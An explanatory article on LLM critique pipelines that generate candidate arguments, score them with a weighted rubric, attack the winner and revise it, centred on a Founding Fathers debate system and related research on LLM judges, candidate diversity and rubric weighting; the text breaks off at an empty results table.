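# Multi-stage LLM critique pipelines that select arguments with a generator, a weighted-rubric validator and an adversarial red team

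## What a critique pipeline is and the terms it uses

A critique pipeline is a chain of language model calls that writes several versions of an argument, scores them, attacks the one with the highest score and repairs it. Alvin Chauhan (2025), in *AI Founding Fathers*, built one that answers questions about present-day American policy in the voices of Alexander Hamilton, Thomas Jefferson and James Madison. In one run, the model answered a question about arms sales in Hamilton's voice. It first wrote three arguments, one orthodox for Hamilton, one unorthodox and one pragmatic. Given a second prompt, it scored all three, and the top scorer went forward. Given a third, it searched for the most damaging objection to that argument. It then drafted replies to the objection, chose between the original text and the repaired versions, and returned a polished statement.

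A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given, called the prompt. Sending the model a prompt and getting text back is a model call. Nothing carries over from one call to the next, so the surrounding software must copy into each prompt whatever that stage needs. A single model can therefore fill every role, and Chauhan used Claude 3 Sonnet for all of them. The literature usually calls each role an agent. Here the word means only a prompted call with one role, though elsewhere it often means a system that plans and acts over many steps.

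The generator writes the candidates, which are rival arguments on the same question. The validator scores them against a list of criteria and sends the highest-scoring one to the red team, which attacks it. (Most writing on AI uses "red team" differently, for people or programs that test a model's safety safeguards.) The final judge then picks among the original argument and its revised versions. An arbiter, which is not part of the pipeline, compares the finished outputs of two systems. Chauhan used an arbiter alongside human reading to decide whether his pipeline beat a shorter one. The validator, final judge and arbiter are all LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to score or compare texts.

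### Why separate writing from judging

A critique pipeline takes more computation than asking the model once for its best argument, and it is used in the hope that judging a text is easier than writing it. Someone who could not write a good short story can often tell which of two is better. If the same holds for language models, a model can improve its output by writing several drafts and picking one. Generating n candidates and keeping the highest scorer is usually called best-of-n selection, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) says this method assumes that verification is easier than generation.

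*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to measure whether a model can improve on its average draft by choosing among several. Let G be the average quality of a single draft, and V(N) the average quality of the draft a model chooses from N of its own. The model has a generation-verification gap if V(N) − G is above zero for some N. The paper tested two small models on short fiction, with each model comparing every pair of its own stories and keeping the one that won most often. The chosen stories beat single drafts more than half the time from N = 2 upwards, and the margin grew with N and was wider for the larger model. GPT-5.2 judged these results, so the experiment directly establishes only that a small model's choices agree with a large one's. A later step provides some support from human judges, who preferred the smaller model, after it was trained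 on its own verdicts, to its untrained version in 70.5% of comparisons.

Whether this carries over to policy arguments depends on the kind of judging they need. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates factual, computational and aesthetic versions of the gap. A model may confirm that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it produces the name. Checking the solution to a puzzle may take far less work than finding it. People recognise great prose that they could never write, though no objective measure can confirm their judgement. Judging an argument about immigration requires all three abilities, since the argument contains facts and inferences and has to strike a reader as strong.

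In mathematics the evidence is fairly encouraging. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports an experiment in which three models checked their own solutions to hard problems step by step, while human annotators decided which steps were correct. The models judged steps correctly more often than they wrote them correctly. But a judge that accepted every step would have an accuracy equal to the share of correct steps, so only accuracy above that share counts as skill.

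Other results suggest the opposite. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 judged answers to ten maths questions and accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials. It also misjudged an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately, because the wrong answers it was shown misled it. GPT-4 is several generations old. More recently, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models had similar accuracy at judging and at answering on two standard benchmarks, with the smaller models worse at judging. To be counted as correct, a judge had to accept the right option and reject every wrong one, which is a stricter test than a single verdict.

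Chandak and colleagues also explain why judging an answer can be harder than producing one. When a question has many acceptable answers, it is easy to find one but hard to determine exactly which answers are acceptable. For example, anyone can draw two networks that differ in structure by adding a link to one of them, but it is much harder to tell whether two large, unfamiliar networks differ. Policy questions seem similar. There are many defensible arguments about arms sales, so it is easier to produce one than to tell whether a given argument is defensible or merely plausible.

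The difficulty of judging an answer also depends on the model that wrote it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 judging models with 15 writing models and found that the writing model's strength strongly affected how many wrong answers the judge caught. Stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, and their remaining errors are harder to spot. Improving the generator may therefore make its errors harder for the validator to catch. Anyone who builds a critique pipeline has to test the assumption that judging is easier than writing, using the kind of arguments the pipeline will handle.

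### Rubrics, scores and comparisons

A rubric is an explicit list of criteria for judging a text. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, an analytic rubric gives a score on each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no checks.

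The validator uses a weighted analytic rubric. If logic counts for 60% of the score and clarity for 40%, an argument with 8 out of 10 for logic and 5 for clarity gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8. A rival with 6 for logic and 9 for clarity gets 7.2 and wins. If logic counts for 75% and clarity for 25%, the first argument wins by 7.25 to 6.75. The texts are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the weights partly decides the result in advance.

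Someone also has to write the criteria, which may be hard even if judging is easy. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* found that models able to judge a given answer still leave out acceptable answers when asked to list them in advance. A rubric that a model writes for itself could have similar gaps.

A judge can apply its criteria by scoring each text without seeing the others (pointwise scoring) or by picking the better of two texts (pairwise comparison). Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows quickly. Three candidates need 3 comparisons and ten need 45, while pointwise scoring needs one call per candidate. They add that pointwise scores may miss small differences and tend to change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model is replaced. Motwani and colleagues preferred pairs because a judge can often tell which of two stories is better even when the absolute quality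 of either is unclear. Chauhan's arbiter combined the two methods by reading two arguments together and giving each its own score.

### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers usually test an LLM judge by having people judge the same texts and comparing the verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, focuses on three widely reported statistics: percentage agreement, Cohen's kappa and correlation.

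Percentage agreement is the share of texts on which two raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that it includes agreement by chance. Suppose two raters each pass 90% of texts at random. They will both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of texts and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance alone.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

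κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two raters agree on 90% of texts and chance agreement is 82%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each rater had passed only half the texts, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 90% would give a kappa of 0.80. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges that agreed with people roughly 79 to 85% of the time but had kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51, though part of that difference arises because the percentages leave out ties.

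Kappa can be misleading when one label dominates. If two raters each fail one text out of 100, but not the same one, they agree on 98 texts, yet kappa is slightly below zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa for this reason, since one label often dominates in safety work. Kappa is hard to interpret without the share of passes and fails.

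Correlation suits numerical scores. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, whatever their level. If a person gives three essays 60, 70 and 80 and the judge gives them 80, 85 and 90, the correlation is 1, although the two never give the same score. The difference in scores doesn't affect which essay is picked as best, because the order is the same. But it matters a good deal for a rule such as "publish anything above 75", because the judge would pass all three essays and the person only one.

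### A short history

The parts of the pipeline existed before they were combined. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compared how well a model could write answers, recognise good ones and describe their faults, which are roughly the abilities behind a generator, a validator and a red team. Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model criticise its own answers against written principles and then rewrite them. In their example, an answer that helped a user get into a neighbour's wifi became a warning that this invades the neighbour's privacy. The revised answers served as training data. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model draft, give feedback and revise in a loop, without any training. This brought large gains on tasks judged by preference but almost none in mathematics, where the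 model mostly missed its own errors.

Also in 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave the first systematic account of "LLM-as-a-judge" and reported that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. Researchers were already scoring outputs on separate dimensions by then, but rubrics became central from 2025, when *Rubrics as Rewards* used weighted criteria as a training signal for tasks whose answers a program cannot easily check. Chauhan's system, from November 2025, combines these methods in one pipeline.

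### True, well reasoned, persuasive

A pipeline can be designed to select for true conclusions, well-reasoned arguments or persuasive arguments. A conclusion is true if it fits the facts. An argument is well reasoned if its premises support its conclusion and it answers the serious objections. It is persuasive if it moves readers towards its conclusion. These qualities often occur without one another. For example, an economist can reason carefully from an incorrect trade figure to a false conclusion, and a slogan can persuade voters without giving any reasons.

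Truth, reasoning and persuasiveness also need different tests. Truth can be checked against facts or outcomes, but when a policy dispute is about values, people may not agree that there is anything to check. Testing reasoning requires competent readers who go through the steps. To test persuasiveness, one can ask readers for their views before and after. An LLM judge's score is not a substitute for any of these tests, and it may match the results of one much better than another. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 matched human preferences nearly equally well, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.49. On a benchmark with objectively correct answers, the same two judges reached 0.28 and 0.88.

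Chauhan's final judge selects arguments for persuasiveness and resilience to criticism, and an argument can have both without being true. Resilience is partly a test of reasoning, but one kind of reply that the system can add to an argument plays down the objection, which may make the text harder to attack without improving its reasoning.

One of Chauhan's cases shows that an answer can score well despite misreading the question. The question invited debate on an immigration policy that favours highly skilled workers. The answer, written in Jefferson's voice, treated the selection of skilled immigrants as a covert defence of hereditary privilege. It also denounced an "aristocracy of talent", although the historical Jefferson favoured a natural aristocracy of talent and merit. Chauhan allows that the answer may contain a subtler criticism of the policy, but he treats it as a misreading. The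 arbiter gave it 85 out of 100 based on structure, depth, support and rhetoric, with no separate score for accuracy or understanding of the question. The shorter pipeline made the same mistake. Generating more candidates would not necessarily have fixed it, because extra sampling can reduce random variation without removing a shared error, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*.

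## How the stages are connected and how candidates are generated

Chauhan compared his eight-stage pipeline with a four-stage one. Both include stages that prepare the material, write the argument and polish it. The longer pipeline adds four stages for scoring, attacking, defending and choosing arguments.

### The eight stages

The first stage, the Selector, receives the question and a profile of the founder. It picks one principle from his philosophy that is relevant to the question, a time he applied it, and a thinker who agreed with him about it. For instance, one Hamilton argument on arms sales rests on the Jay Treaty, a 1794 agreement with Britain.

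The second stage, the Researcher, is a database search and uses no language model. Chauhan's software has already turned each passage of the founders' writings into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The Researcher builds several queries from the Selector's brief, retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to each query's, and outputs a dossier of quotations. Each passage is labeled with its author, and the search covers only the founder in question, so a passage by Jefferson cannot be used as evidence of Hamilton's views.

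The Thinker, the generator, receives the brief and the dossier and writes three candidates. The validator and the red team follow, as already described. The Strategist receives the weakness the red team found and writes three replies to it. The final judge may work one of these replies into the argument. The Communicator then rewrites the result in the founder's style.

```
brief      = Selector(question, profile)
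dossier    = Researcher(brief, author = founder)   # search, no model
candidates = Thinker(brief, dossier)               # three arguments
winner     = Validator(candidates)                 # highest score
weakness   = RedTeam(winner)                       # one objection
replies    = Strategist(weakness)                  # three replies
final      = FinalJudge(winner, replies)           # original or revision
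statement  = Communicator(final, profile)
```

No stage scores the statement after the Communicator rewrites it. If the rewrite weakens a qualification or drops a step in the reasoning, the pipeline has no way to correct the error.

### Engineering choices

Every stage must return its output as JSON, a text format with labelled fields that software can read reliably. A model may mix the JSON with its reasoning, so Chauhan uses two calls for each prompted stage. The model reasons through the task and answers in the first call, then extracts a clean JSON object from that response in the second. Chauhan says this improved reliability dramatically, but he gives no failure rates with and without the second call. Seven of the eight stages use a model, so a full run should take 14 calls, compared with 6 for the shorter pipeline.

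The prompts are in a text file separate from the program code, so anyone can change the validator's weights or the red team's instructions by editing a few lines and running the same program again. This makes it easy to test one change at a time.

Information flows only forward. Chauhan compares the arrangement to an assembly line and notes that one can inspect each stage's output. The strict order also fixes the cost of a run in advance and guarantees that it ends, but it rules out some useful responses to failure. The validator cannot reject all three candidates, so if they score 4.1, 3.9 and 3.5 out of 10, the one with 4.1 still goes forward. If the red team then finds a fatal objection, the pipeline cannot return to the runner-up, even if the objection doesn't apply to it. The final judge chooses among four versions of the same argument.

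Early mistakes are especially harmful in this design because all three candidates depend on the Selector's single brief, so a poor choice of principle there would affect all of them. This could explain Jefferson's misreading of the immigration question, though Chauhan instead suspects that the model's strong association of Jefferson with egalitarianism overrode the question's wording. Either way, the validator would have had no sound candidate to pick.

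An alternative is to connect the stages in a loop. *Mind_Matrix at CQs-Gen 2025* (Mahmud, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) does this for a related task, writing three questions that expose weaknesses in an argument. The model rates its three best questions from 1 to 5. If the average is below 3.5, or if two questions share too many words, the program changes its settings and tries again, up to five times. If no set passes, it keeps the best one so far. The same model writes and rates the questions, and the paper lists hallucinated ratings among its limitations. One of the settings changes is to lower the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice. Lower temperatures tend to make drafts more alike, so this change is poorly suited to reducing repetition.

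Chauhan could add a similar loop with a minimum validator score and a rule for bringing back the runner-up. Both would require scores that are roughly comparable across questions.

### Why near-identical candidates are no help

Selection works by exploiting differences in quality. Suppose the quality of candidates has a standard deviation of σ, and the qualities of any two candidates for the same question have a correlation of ρ, because they come from the same model and the same brief. Each candidate's quality then has a part that all of them share and a part of its own. Choosing among them can improve only the second part, which has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). If quality follows a bell curve and the judge always picks the best candidate, the average gain over a random pick is

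gain = c × σ × √(1 − ρ)

The value of c depends on the number of candidates, and is about 0.85 for three and 1.42 for eight. With σ at 10 points, three uncorrelated candidates give a gain of 8.5 points. If ρ is 0.9, the gain falls to 2.7 points, and using eight candidates raises it only to 4.5. If the candidates are identical, the gain is zero however good the judge is. Real judges make mistakes, so these figures are upper limits.

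The candidates therefore have to differ in more than wording, since three paraphrases of an argument will have nearly the same quality. They also have to be good enough to compete. Chauhan's rubric gives 60% of the weight to consistency with the founder's principles, which probably puts the Thinker's unorthodox argument at a disadvantage. If the orthodox argument nearly always wins, generating the other two rarely changes the result. Chauhan does not report how often each type won.

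### How alike a model's outputs are

The simplest way to get several candidates is to send the same prompt several times, which is called repeated sampling. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how much variety this gives by having each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times and measuring how similar the answers' embeddings were. A score of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to one request was above 0.8. A sampling method meant to increase variety reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

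Much of the similarity in these figures comes from answering the same question in the same format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the basic measurement with 15 newer models and found an average similarity of 0.805. But even when two answers to the same prompt used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, their similarity was typically 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The models still repeat ideas to some extent, since the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Of 750 metaphors for time, 80.5% involved a river. People are fond of that metaphor too, and neither study measured how varied human answers to the same prompts would be.

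*Argument Collapse* (2026) does compare models' arguments with people's, and it covers public questions, so it is closer to Chauhan's case. With prompts designed to produce variety, 45% of GPT's main arguments were unique, compared with 65.3% of the main arguments people made in the same debates. A typical model covered only about half of the groups of arguments that people made. In one set of debates, between 47.6% and 60.3% of the models' arguments overlapped substantially with something a person had said, and in another only 27.6% did. The rest may be original, or people may have had good reason not to make them.

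Training seems to cause much of the similarity between answers. Developers train models on human preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer familiar text, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that training on example answers preserves variety and that a common form of preference training reduces it. After such training, the answers to between 40% and 79% of the questions in one benchmark all had the same meaning. Those questions are factual, so agreement is less of a fault than it would be in a debate.

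### What increases variety

Raising the temperature is an unreliable way to get more varied candidates. High temperatures can make text incoherent, and *The One-Word Census* (2026) cites evidence that model providers do not always apply the settings a user requests. It also cites a benchmark in which larger models often gave less varied output than smaller ones from the same family. Replacing the generator with a stronger model may therefore raise the average quality of the candidates but give the validator a less varied set to choose from.

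Asking for several answers in one call often produces more variety than making separate calls. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the lack of variety to the separate call. A model may be able to describe a wide range of opinions and still give much the same one each time it answers. One way around this is verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and then draws one from the list. Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, likewise found that requesting several critical questions at once reduced repetition compared with separate requests. Chauhan's Thinker returns its three arguments together, so the model can take the first into account when it writes the second.

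Changing the prompt also helps, though it is less clear how much. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for a metaphor in five ways, and all five made the embeddings more varied. The most effective rewording cast the model as a poet known for startling images. But when a language model sorted the answers by core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. Among the answers that could be sorted, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The share of answers that fitted no category roughly doubled, which makes both results harder to interpret.

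The poet prompt combined a persona with an instruction to avoid clichés, and the instruction may account for most of the effect. Personas alone have a mixed record. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) counted the survey questions on which a model gave the same response every time. There were 10 without a persona and between 6 and 17 with one, and the count was highest for a liberal persona. *CriticalBrew at CQs-Gen 2025* (El Baff, Opitz and Diallo, 2025) gave its agents easy-going or overconfident personalities and found that the choice had little or no effect on the quality of the results. The first experiment measured variety within a persona and the second measured quality, so neither shows whether candidates from several different personas would differ more from one another.

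Another option is to generate candidates with different models, though their answers can still be similar. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between the answers of different models, and two models from the same developer wrote an identical motto for a social media page. However, the lower end of that range is about what Schaeffer and colleagues measured for answers with different ideas, so some pairs of models may still provide useful variety. Developers can also train a model to value variety. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) lists several training methods that reward both variety and quality, but someone who only sends prompts to a finished model cannot use them.

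Prompted stances, as in Chauhan's system, have a practical advantage over all of these because they specify how the candidates should differ, so a reader can check whether they do. Orthodox, unorthodox and pragmatic stances differ in ways that matter in a political argument, whereas random sampling may vary only the phrasing. However, the labels do not guarantee different reasoning. A pragmatic Hamilton and an orthodox Hamilton might both defend arms sales on the grounds that the sales strengthen American industry. Chauhan does not report how much his candidates differed. Counting their distinct claims would be a better test than comparing embeddings, because Schaeffer and colleagues' rewordings changed the embeddings much more clearly than the number of ideas.

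### The critical-question systems

Some of the best evidence on generating and selecting candidates comes from a competition at the 2025 Workshop on Argument Mining, described in *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025). Each system received a short argumentative text, such as a speech from a presidential debate, and had to return three questions that could undermine its arguments. Journalists had labelled a set of reference questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid. Each new question took the label of the most similar reference question, and the organisers judged those that matched none. A system's score was the percentage of its questions that were useful. The test had only 34 texts, or 102 questions per system, so the winner's lead over the second team, 67.6% to 62.7%, amounts to five questions.

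Favero and colleagues won with a generator that wrote eight questions and a judge that picked three. Four of the eight had to draw on argumentation schemes, which are standard patterns of reasoning, such as an appeal to expert opinion, that each have typical weak points. The other four had no such guidance. In tests with small models, this mixture produced 62.4% useful questions after selection, compared with 57.7% without schemes and 56.5% when a single prompt with schemes produced all the questions. Calvo Figueras and colleagues report that another team's questions became rigid when its prompts included schemes, and that several teams did no better or did worse with schemes. Variety did not guarantee quality either, since the team with the most varied questions came last.

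The judge added much less than it could have. In one experiment with eight questions per text, picking three at random gave 55.9% useful questions and the judge's choice gave 59.3%. A perfect choice would have given 93.5%, so good candidates were usually available. The judge achieved 3.4 of the 37.6 points that perfect selection would have gained over random choice, a recovery of 9%. The exact figure is uncertain because the automatic labels are imperfect and many questions matched no reference, but the gap is too wide for these problems to explain all of it.

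Another of their results is relevant to Chauhan's use of one model for every stage. When Llama 3.1 selected from its own questions, 53.2% were useful, the same share as without a judge. Three judges from other model families raised the share to between 56.8% and 57.6%. The models and the differences are small, and the winning entry used GPT-4o both to generate and to select questions, so one model can do both jobs reasonably well.

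Favero and colleagues also told their judge to treat repeated questions as important, and this improved the results. Several drafts may raise the same question because it identifies an obvious flaw, so repetition can be evidence of importance, despite the case for variety. A repeated policy argument is more ambiguous, since it may be strong or may just be a cliché the model often produces.

The method of selection seems to matter less than one might expect. El Baff and colleagues had a judge pick three questions directly, score each on several criteria, or rank them on each criterion. With their two larger models, all three methods gave 78% useful questions on the development data. A more elaborate method that used a separate prompt for each question and criterion did slightly worse. *Webis at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) and *ARG2ST at CQs-Gen 2025* (Ramponi, Genoni and Tonelli, 2025) trained small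 classifiers to select questions, and both reported better results than without selection. Calvo Figueras and colleagues found that prompted judges generally did better than these classifiers, but the comparison is rough because the teams used different generators.

### Google's Co-Scientist

The critical-question systems mostly stop after selection. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that takes a scientist's research goal and keeps generating, criticising and revising hypotheses to test. It has counterparts to most of Chauhan's stages, but they run repeatedly and in no fixed order. A supervisor program selects which to run next, partly based on which ways of producing hypotheses have worked so far.

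The Generation agent writes hypotheses in several ways. It searches the literature, simulates debates between experts, and builds chains of assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true. To add variety, it also reviews the existing hypotheses for areas they don't cover. The Reflection agent then acts as a peer reviewer. It first discards hypotheses that a quick review shows are flawed or already known, then reviews the rest more fully with a literature search. Unlike Chauhan's validator, this stage can reject a candidate outright.

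The remaining hypotheses are ranked in a tournament with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each starts at 1,200 points and gains or loses points in pairwise comparisons, gaining more for beating a stronger opponent. The top hypotheses are compared through a simulated debate over several turns, and lower-ranked ones in a single turn, which takes less compute. A Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so the system can remove duplicates and match similar ideas against each other.

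The Evolution agent improves the top-ranked hypotheses by combining them, simplifying them or filling gaps in their reasoning. It adds each revision as a new hypothesis instead of replacing the old one, so a bad revision cannot displace the original without winning matches. Chauhan's pipeline gives less protection. Its final judge can still choose the unrevised argument, but the runners-up have already been dropped, while Co-Scientist's stay in the tournament. A Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts. For example, if most reviews of a proposed drug for a brain disease include the criticism that it cannot reach the brain, all later reviews will include a check for this.

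Gottweis and colleagues tested several of these parts separately, which Chauhan did not do. The reviewer gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and a more accurate 2.38 with one. Revision by the Evolution agent raised precision on a set of difficult science questions from 70.9% to 75.4%. The Meta-review agent's summaries barely improved the judging of answers to the same kind of question, but they helped more on a dataset the team built itself.

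The evidence for Co-Scientist as a whole is more mixed. Its ratings rose steadily as it used more computation on 203 research goals, but they come from the system's own comparisons and, according to the paper, are not an independent measure of truth. When experts ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 goals, Co-Scientist had the best average rank, at 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected by chance. Laboratory tests give a firmer check. Experts chose five existing drugs from the system's top suggestions for leukaemia, and three of them inhibited the cancer cells. Because every drug came from the top of the ranking and experts made the final choice, it is hard to tell how much the tournament contributed to this result.

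Like Chauhan's validator, a tournament can pick a winner even when every candidate is weak. *EvoSci* (2026), a later system for generating scientific ideas, used a tournament to evaluate its output. In each comparison, the judge was told that a leading AI conference had accepted one of the two ideas and rejected the other. The winner received a point, so some idea always came out ahead, even if the conference would have rejected them all. Co-Scientist reduces this risk by reviewing ideas separately before the tournament, and a critique pipeline could do the same by setting a minimum standard before it compares candidates.

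## How the validator scores candidates with a weighted rubric

Chauhan's validator scores each candidate on three criteria. Consistency with the founder's principles carries 60% of the weight, consistency with his personality 25%, and intellectual strength 15%.

### The formula and a worked example

If s₁ is a candidate's score on the first criterion and w₁ is that criterion's weight, and so on for K criteria, then

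score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

The weights add up to 1, so the total stays on the same scale as the separate scores. In the invented example below, the validator scores three candidates out of 10 on each criterion.

| Candidate | Principles (60%) | Personality (25%) | Intellectual strength (15%) | Weighted total | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthodox | 9 | 7 | 6 | 8.05 | 7.33 |
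| Unorthodox | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7.10 | 8.00 |
| Pragmatic | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7.85 | 7.67 |

The orthodox argument scores 0.60 × 9 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.15 × 6 = 8.05 and wins. With equal weights, the ranking reverses and the unorthodox argument wins with 8.00. If the other two weights keep their ratio of 25 to 15, the orthodox argument wins when the principles weight is above 50%, the pragmatic argument wins between 36% and 50%, and the unorthodox argument wins below 36%.

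The weights also determine how far a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. One point for principles adds as much to the total as four points for intellectual strength. On a scale from 1 to 10, the largest possible lead in intellectual strength is 9 points, which adds 1.35 to the total and offsets a deficit of at most 2.25 points on principles. The unorthodox argument is 3 points behind on principles, so it cannot win on intellectual strength alone.

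Fidelity to the founder accounts for 85% of the score. This is reasonable in a system meant to imitate historical figures, but it makes the score a poor guide to whether an argument is right. The rubric has no criterion for factual accuracy or for answering the question. If an argument relied on an invented treaty clause, the validator could mark it down for intellectual strength, but a drop from 8 to 4 would lower the total by only 0.6 points, and one extra point for principles would cancel it. The Jefferson answer that misread the immigration question could still score well on fidelity, because its attack on hereditary privilege sounds like him.

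The arbiter uses four equally weighted criteria, none of which is fidelity to the founder. The validator therefore picks candidates largely on criteria that the arbiter does not use, so making the validator better at recognising Hamilton's views might not raise the arbiter's scores.

### Choices in building a rubric

A criterion can be binary (met or not met) or graded on a scale. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework that supports both and tests it on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, using one binary criterion, factual accuracy, and four graded ones. The judge matched the reference label for factual accuracy in 87% of cases. On the graded criteria, it matched exactly in only 38% to 58% of cases but was within one step in 85% to 93%. Exact matches are easier with two labels than with several, and with only one binary criterion, the test cannot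 show whether the higher exact agreement came from the binary format or from what the criterion measured.

Binary criteria suit questions with a clear threshold, such as whether an argument cites a real precedent. They would often be too coarse for Chauhan's purposes, because if all three candidates counted as consistent with Hamilton's principles, they would tie on the most heavily weighted criterion.

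A validator can score the whole rubric in one call or score one criterion at a time. Chauhan's validator scores three candidates on three criteria in one call, so the model produces all nine scores after seeing the rival arguments. Scoring each criterion of each candidate separately would take nine calls. The usual reason for doing so is that a judge may confuse one criterion with another. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three LLM judges both ways on about 5,000 judgments from seven benchmarks. With separate calls, the cost rose much less than the number of calls did, because the price depends on the amount of text. The paper's main conclusions, about how the judges compare with cheaper classifiers, were the same either way.

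Separate calls can also remove useful context. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, edited good answers to violate particular criteria, then asked two judges to identify exactly which ones. Telling the judge which broader headings a criterion belonged to raised accuracy in all six settings, by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. When the judge instead checked the headings first and skipped those that seemed fine, accuracy fell in all six, because wrongly skipping a heading hid every violation under it. A validator that scores one criterion per call could therefore include a line on where the criterion fits in the rubric.

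Some faults are easier to handle with a penalty. In *Autorubric*, a criterion can have a negative weight, which lowers the score if the judge finds the fault. The program then divides the total by the sum of the positive weights and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the Founding Fathers rubric had a penalty of 0.10 for a false historical claim. On this scale, a false claim would reduce the orthodox argument's score from 0.805 to 0.705, and the pragmatic argument would win with 0.785. Awarding 0.10 for the absence of false claims would give the same ranking after rescaling, unless penalties reduced several candidates to zero, leaving them tied.

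Either version works only if the judge can detect false claims. A validator that sees the candidates but not the historical documents may be unable to tell whether a quotation is genuine. *Autorubric* lets the judge mark a criterion as impossible to assess. The user decides in advance whether such a criterion counts as a failure, earns partial credit or is left out of the total.

Chauhan's validator also calculates the total itself. Ordinary code would be safer, since a language model can produce a total that does not match its own scores. Rao and Callison-Burch ask the model only for verdicts and add them up in code. A program that stores the separate scores can also recalculate the totals with other weights, as in the table above, without calling the model again.

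The separate scores can also serve as feedback. Chauhan's validator gives the red team only the text of the winning argument, not its score on each criterion. In one *Autorubric* demonstration, a small model reviewed ten scientific papers, and another model rewrote its instructions to address the criteria that the reviews had failed. The reviews' average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85. Because the same rubric supplied the feedback and the final grades, part of this gain may come from writing to the rubric. When a second grader scored fresh reviews, the rise was smaller, from 0.58 to 0.74.

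### How much the weights matter

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether it is worth choosing weights carefully. Yang, Pan and colleagues argue in *Not All Criteria Matter* that it is. In one of their examples, a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France loses to an incorrect one with a heading and a friendly closing, because each point of style counts as much as the correct answer. In another, a response gets triple credit for a single recommendation because three criteria describe it. Chauhan's rubric may have a similar overlap, since an argument that follows Hamilton's principles will often sound like Hamilton too.

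The most obvious way to set weights is to ask a language model for them. Yang and colleagues instead ask it which of two criteria matters more for the question, and repeat this for every pair. They show each pair in both orders and accept a preference only if the two answers agree. A preferred criterion should then have α times the weight of the other, where α is a fixed number above 1. If there is no clear preference, the ratio is 1. The program puts these ratios in a square table, or matrix, A, and looks for weights w that satisfy

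A w = λ w

with the largest possible λ. This solution is the principal eigenvector of the matrix. When all the ratios are compatible, each one equals the ratio between the two weights. The model's preferences may also contradict one another, for instance by placing A above B, B above C and C above A. If the inconsistency exceeds a set limit, the model compares the pairs again with its earlier reasons in view, and the program keeps the new answers only if they are more consistent.

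Suppose the model ranks principles above personality and personality above intellectual strength. With α = 3, the weights are about 58%, 28% and 14%, close to Chauhan's, and the orthodox argument in the example wins. With α = 2, they are about 49%, 31% and 20%, and the pragmatic argument wins by 7.80 to 7.79. The comparisons determine the order of the criteria, and α determines how unequal their weights are. Yang and colleagues found that average accuracy changed little once α was at least 2, but a close decision can still depend on it.

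The tests used six benchmarks of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Every method used the same criteria and verdicts on them, and only the weights differed. The table gives the share of pairs in which the better response got the higher score.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights requested directly | Weights from pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
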